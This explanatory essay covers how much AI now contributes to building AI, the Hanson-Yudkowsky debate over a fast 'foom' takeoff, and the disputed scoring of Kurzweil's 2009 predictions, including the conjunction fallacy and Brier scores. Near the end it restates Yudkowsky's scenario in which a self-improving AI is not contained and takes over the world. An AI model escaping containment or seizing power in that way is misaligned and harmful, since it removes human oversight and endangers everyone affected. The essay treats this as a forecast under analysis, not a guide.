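AI now does a substantial part of the work of building AI. According to GovAI, AI wrote a few percent of the code Anthropic approved in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

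Research depends on experiments, computing power and good judgement as well as code, so eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and develops its successor on its own, as neither achieved nor inevitable. In September 2026 GovAI judged that the productivity gains hadn't yet reached the threshold for an explosion but that newer systems were probably approaching it.

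Progress has nevertheless sped up. The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks that an AI completes successfully half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human. This length doubled about every 196 days over the whole period from 2019 to 2025, but about every 131 days from 2023 onward. At the faster rate, it grows 4% in a week and nearly fiftyfold in two years. It is hard to tell how much of the speedup comes from AI helping with research, because AI companies also greatly increased their staff and computing power.

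These rates are well below those Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in their closing statements of 2008. On 10 December, Hanson took Yudkowsky's forecast to require about sixty doublings of an AI's capability in roughly a week, or one every 2.8 hours. Yudkowsky answered that programmers would first spend some years bringing the AI to a critical point, after which it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude (about seven to twenty doublings) before it had nanotechnology. At METR's faster rate, seven doublings would take two and a half years. The comparison is rough because the length of tasks an AI can do isn't the same as its overall power.

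In "What I Think, If Not Why", posted the next day, Yudkowsky tried to show why a foom would look fast to people. A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century, and he called the range between them a narrow window. This isn't very convincing, because if a week and a century are close together on that scale, the argument gives little reason to expect a foom to take a week rather than a century. Processor speed also doesn't help much while an AI is waiting for an experiment to finish.

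He wrote in the same post that a well-designed mind could learn from a small group of programmers and, later, a large store of electronic data. Today's models do learn from such data, but they need far more of it than he hoped. GovAI warns that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress, though models can also learn from their own attempts at problems with checkable answers.

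As for locality, no company has yet pulled far ahead of the others. The top models in the Epoch comparison described earlier came from two companies and had similar scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use AI to develop AI, so the feedback is happening at several companies at once. This is closer to what Hanson expected, although a handful of companies is much less than the whole economy.

The leading AI companies may not stay this close if progress accelerates, because a lead of the same length would then represent more progress. If progress became ten times as fast at the leading company, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. The leader could get far ahead without a one-week foom, provided its rivals couldn't copy its methods within those three months.

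## Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and what Yudkowsky drew from them

Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about an event that nobody could yet check, but Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 were nearly due. Kurzweil had invented a reading machine for blind people and developed commercial speech recognition. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted what life would be like in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He based these predictions on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that engineers use each generation of information technology to build the next, so the technology's power per dollar grows exponentially.

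*Disappointment in the Future* consists mostly of a list that a member of the ImmInst forum, where people discussed life extension, had compiled from the book. It has 31 items, in paraphrase. Six of them give the flavour:

| Prediction for 2009 | December 2008 | Late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Portable computers are dramatically lighter and thinner | True | True |
| Dictation software produces most text | False | Phones take dictation accurately, but most people still type |
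| People commonly use telephones that translate as they talk | False | Several phones translate calls live |
| Computers reliably recognise their owners' faces | Rare | Routine |
| People typically have a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies | False | Many wear a watch and earbuds linked to a phone, but few carry a dozen devices |
| Long-distance highways steer cars by means of sensors in the road | False | Driverless taxis operate in some cities, with the sensors on the car |

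Yudkowsky didn't mark any item right or wrong. He posted the list 13 months before the end of 2009, and a few commenters thought it was too early to judge because much of the gain from exponential growth comes at the end. Their objection was reasonable, since anything that doubles every year for ten years makes about half its total gain in the tenth. Translation apps, for example, reached phones in the last months of 2009. But the people who judged the predictions after the deadline still rejected a great many of them.

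### The lesson about details

Yudkowsky opened the post by complaining that people sell visions of the future as entertainment, and that television stations interview pundits without checking what they predicted three years earlier. He wanted readers to ask, "Where are you pulling all these burdensome details from, anyway?" rather than conclude that technology is naturally slow. He thought anyone who laughed at Kurzweil and then offered an amazing prediction of their own had also missed the point. Accurate beliefs about the future, he wrote, take far more work than that, and often nobody can get the necessary information.

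Burdensome details are specifics that make a forecast more vivid but less probable. In an earlier post, *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky asked readers how many such details their favourite futurist added. He advised taking each detail separately and asking how the forecaster could know it. For example, if someone describes a nanotechnology arms race that begins when China rejects a treaty, a reader could ask how they know it will be China.

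The advice follows from the conjunction rule of probability. P(A and B) can't be greater than P(A), because A happens whenever A and B both happen. If a forecast has five independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all five come true is only 0.8^5, or about 33%.

People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than one of the events in it. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, describe an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Students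 made the same mistake about a hypothetical flood that would drown more than a thousand people, giving 2.2% to such a flood anywhere in North America and 3.1% to one after an earthquake in California.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves, and the question about Poland may have reminded people of a danger they had overlooked. A dice game avoids this problem because the same people saw both options. The die had four green faces and two red ones, and players would win $25 if the sequence they picked turned up somewhere in 20 rolls. The options included RGRRR and GRGRRR. GRGRRR contains RGRRR, so it can win only if RGRRR wins too. Yet 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose GRGRRR, because its larger share of green makes it look more like what the die would produce. Adding a plausible cause makes a scenario more credible in much the same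 way, which is why Tversky and Kahneman thought it risky to judge probabilities using detailed scenarios.

### Whether details explain Kurzweil's misses

Some items combine several claims, and a strict judge marks the whole item wrong if any of them fails. One entry, for example, gives every student a computer that weighs less than a pound, is thin and soft, and takes its instructions mainly by voice and a pencil-like pointer. John Rennie noted the same habit of adding details in his IEEE Spectrum article *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010). Nobody would have disagreed if Kurzweil had written only that personal computers would come in many shapes and sizes, but he also predicted that they would be built into rings and earrings.

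33% is probably too low for items like these, because their details aren't independent. Good speech recognition would have made several of them true at once. If the first detail has a probability of 80%, and each of the other four has a probability of 95% once the earlier ones are true, the whole item has a probability of 65%.

The conjunction rule makes a single prediction with several parts less likely to come true, but it doesn't lower the share of separate predictions that come true. If each of 31 predictions were 80% likely, Kurzweil should have got about 25 right. A commenter who went through the list counted nine on a generous reading. Some of the failed predictions were simple claims, such as that at least half of all transactions would take place online, or that most portable computers would have no keyboard.

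One could stretch Yudkowsky's complaint to cover these, since "at least half" and "by 2009" are details too, and Kurzweil had little evidence for either. That may well be what Yudkowsky meant, but it doesn't explain why the dates were so often wrong in the same direction.

The commenters had better explanations for that. Several blamed speech recognition, which was Kurzweil's own field. Six of the 31 predictions require a machine to understand speech, so one misjudgement made all six wrong. One commenter thought that machines would need something close to human knowledge of context to tell similar phrases apart. Another pointed out that accurate dictation software was already on sale, but few people wanted it because a keyboard suited most tasks better. A later commenter counted six of the seven purely technical predictions as correct, but only five of the 24 that depended on how people would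 behave.

The conclusion that Yudkowsky told readers not to draw is partly true, since people took up new technology more slowly than Kurzweil expected. But a list like this can't show that technology in general is slow, because it hardly ever reveals that a forecaster expected too little. Nearly every item predicts that something will be common by 2009. If it became common in 2003, the prediction simply counts as correct, and if something important arrived that Kurzweil didn't foresee, it isn't on the list. For example, none of the 31 items resembles Facebook, which started in 2004.

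### Why the scores run from 6% to 94%

In January 2010, Kurzweil told a blogger that he had made 108 predictions for 2009 and that 89 were "entirely correct". That October, Kurzweil (2010) went through them one by one in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, this time counting 147 predictions and rating 115 as entirely correct.

For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had nine outside volunteers rate 172 statements from the book on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A separate group, recruited through a volunteering site called Youtopia, gave harsher ratings. In 2020 Armstrong had 34 people rate 105 statements about 2019. The programmer Dan Luu assessed Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions and found 7% of them accurate.

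| Judge | Predictions | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commenter in 2008, strict reading | 31, for 2009 | 6% | Not given |
| Same commenter, generous reading | 31, for 2009 | 29% | Not given |
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108, for 2009 | 82%, or 94% with near misses | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147, for 2009 | 78%, or 86% with near misses | 2% |
| Nine volunteers, 2013 | 172, for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
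| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | 172, for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105, for 2019 | About 24% | About 65% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% | Not given |

Much of the disagreement is over what words mean. Kurzweil marked his prediction of a dozen computers per person "essentially correct" by counting printers and the separate processors inside each device. He marked the prediction about keyboards correct because music players and cameras don't have them. He acknowledged that most text didn't come from dictation, but still marked that prediction "partially correct". He also used "essentially correct" for things he expected within a couple of years, so a forecast could miss its date and still count as a success. He defended this by saying that his critics had expected such things decades later or never.

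Kurzweil read his predictions loosely or literally, depending on which helped him. He defended a prediction about displays built into glasses by noting that he had never said they would be common. He had said that three-dimensional chips would be common, and he insisted that they were, but IEEE Spectrum cited a market survey that expected them to reach only about 25% of the memory market, and 6% of the rest of the chip market, by 2015.

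A forecaster's score also depends on how the judge divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's assessors received this as two predictions. One assessor marked the first false and the second true, but wondered whether predicting that local roads would stay the same deserved credit. Counting predictions separately can also lower a score, since a forecaster whose four predictions all depend on one invention can be marked wrong four times for a single mistake.

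The volunteers' assessment seems the most trustworthy of these, because there were several of them and they had no reputation at stake, though some may have known too little about the latest products. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, thought the predictions surprisingly good and Kurzweil's own assessment of them very inaccurate. The later results are worse for Kurzweil's method, because his record for 2019 was poorer than for 2009. If he had merely been a few years early, the longer forecast should have done better, since the trends had more time to develop. His predictions about virtual reality did the most damage to his record. The assessors agreed unanimously on only five statements, which they all judged false, and all five were about virtual or remote contact that would feel real.

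### What a fair score would need

Hanson commented on Yudkowsky's post that scoring forecasts properly requires a probability for each item and somebody else's forecast of the same items. Without these, people have to guess how sure Kurzweil was and what others would have said in 1999.

Kurzweil gave no probabilities for his predictions, so they can't be graded with a measure like the Brier score, which takes a forecaster's confidence into account. The score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Kurzweil's prediction that most text would be dictated failed. A forecaster who gave it a 90% chance would score 0.81 on that item, while one who gave it 30% would score 0.09.

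It's also unclear whether 42% is good without a rival forecast to compare it with. Armstrong called even 30% much better than chance, but when a commenter asked how he had worked out the chance rate, he said it was a subjective impression. Someone else remembered reading the book in high school and noting in the margins which predictions seemed right. If those notes survived, they would have been almost exactly the comparison Hanson wanted.

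Forecasts about AI now come closer to this standard, but they have mostly underestimated progress, whereas Kurzweil overestimated it. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts from several groups. The public and the superforecasters, generalists with strong track records, underestimated the results most. AI experts did better but were also too low, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too high. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

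This supports Yudkowsky's warning against treating a list of failed predictions as evidence that technology advances slowly. It doesn't vindicate Kurzweil, because he was wrong about everyday habits, such as keyboard use, which can stay the same while models' test scores and companies' revenue rise.

The forecasting platform Metaculus meets both of Hanson's conditions when it compares people with machines, because they give probabilities on the same questions. In Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), ten professional forecasters scored 0.26 points per question higher than the ten best AI systems, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap was about 20 points. But the summer 2026 questions covered only May to August, and nobody has a comparable record for forecasts ten years ahead, let alone for the kind of event Yudkowsky was predicting.

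### Yudkowsky's own scenario

In the takeoff story that Hanson summarised, an AI below human level improves itself, passes people within a week, is not contained, and takes over the world. By the conjunction rule, the whole story is less likely than its least likely step. Yudkowsky was open to this criticism, and he in effect dropped a burdensome detail when he gave up the one-week timescale on 11 December.

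He gave a more general reply in "Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.", posted on 9 December and reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky. He argued that it helps to imagine several ways the future could go instead of putting all one's effort into a single prediction. If many separate routes lead to foom, the forecast is right if any one of them works. "A or B or C" is at least as probable as any one of the three, though such an argument tends to sound weak because the speaker seems not to know what will happen.

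This reply is sound for independent routes. Three such routes with a 20% chance each would give a 49% chance that at least one succeeds. But Yudkowsky's routes aren't independent. Most of them depend on improvements not becoming too hard to find, and on one project being able to keep its gains from its rivals. If there is only a 30% chance that both assumptions hold, and the 20% figures apply only when they do, the total falls to 15%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why adding more routes doesn't help if the shared assumptions fail.

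Yudkowsky also drew a warning from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had been right about the growth of computing power but wrong about when AI would arrive. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that a brain does the equivalent of about 10^13 calculations a second, and expected machines to match it by around 2010. By 2008 the fastest supercomputer could already do about a hundred times as many, but no machine was anywhere near human intelligence. Moravec had decades of data on the growth of computing power, but almost none on how to get from sufficient hardware to a working mind. Yudkowsky's guess that such a mind could run on a 2008 desktop computer also went beyond the data on computing power.

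Kurzweil may turn out to be right about the date of his best-known forecast but wrong about how it would come true. He has a $20,000 bet that a computer will pass as human in conversation by 2029, and he expected researchers to achieve this by reverse engineering the brain. Neuroscientists and AI researchers called his timetable highly unrealistic in 2010, IEEE Spectrum reported. People now often mistake language models for humans in short text conversations, although the bet sets a stricter test. But developers got this far by training models on enormous amounts of text, without first working out how the brain produces conversation.
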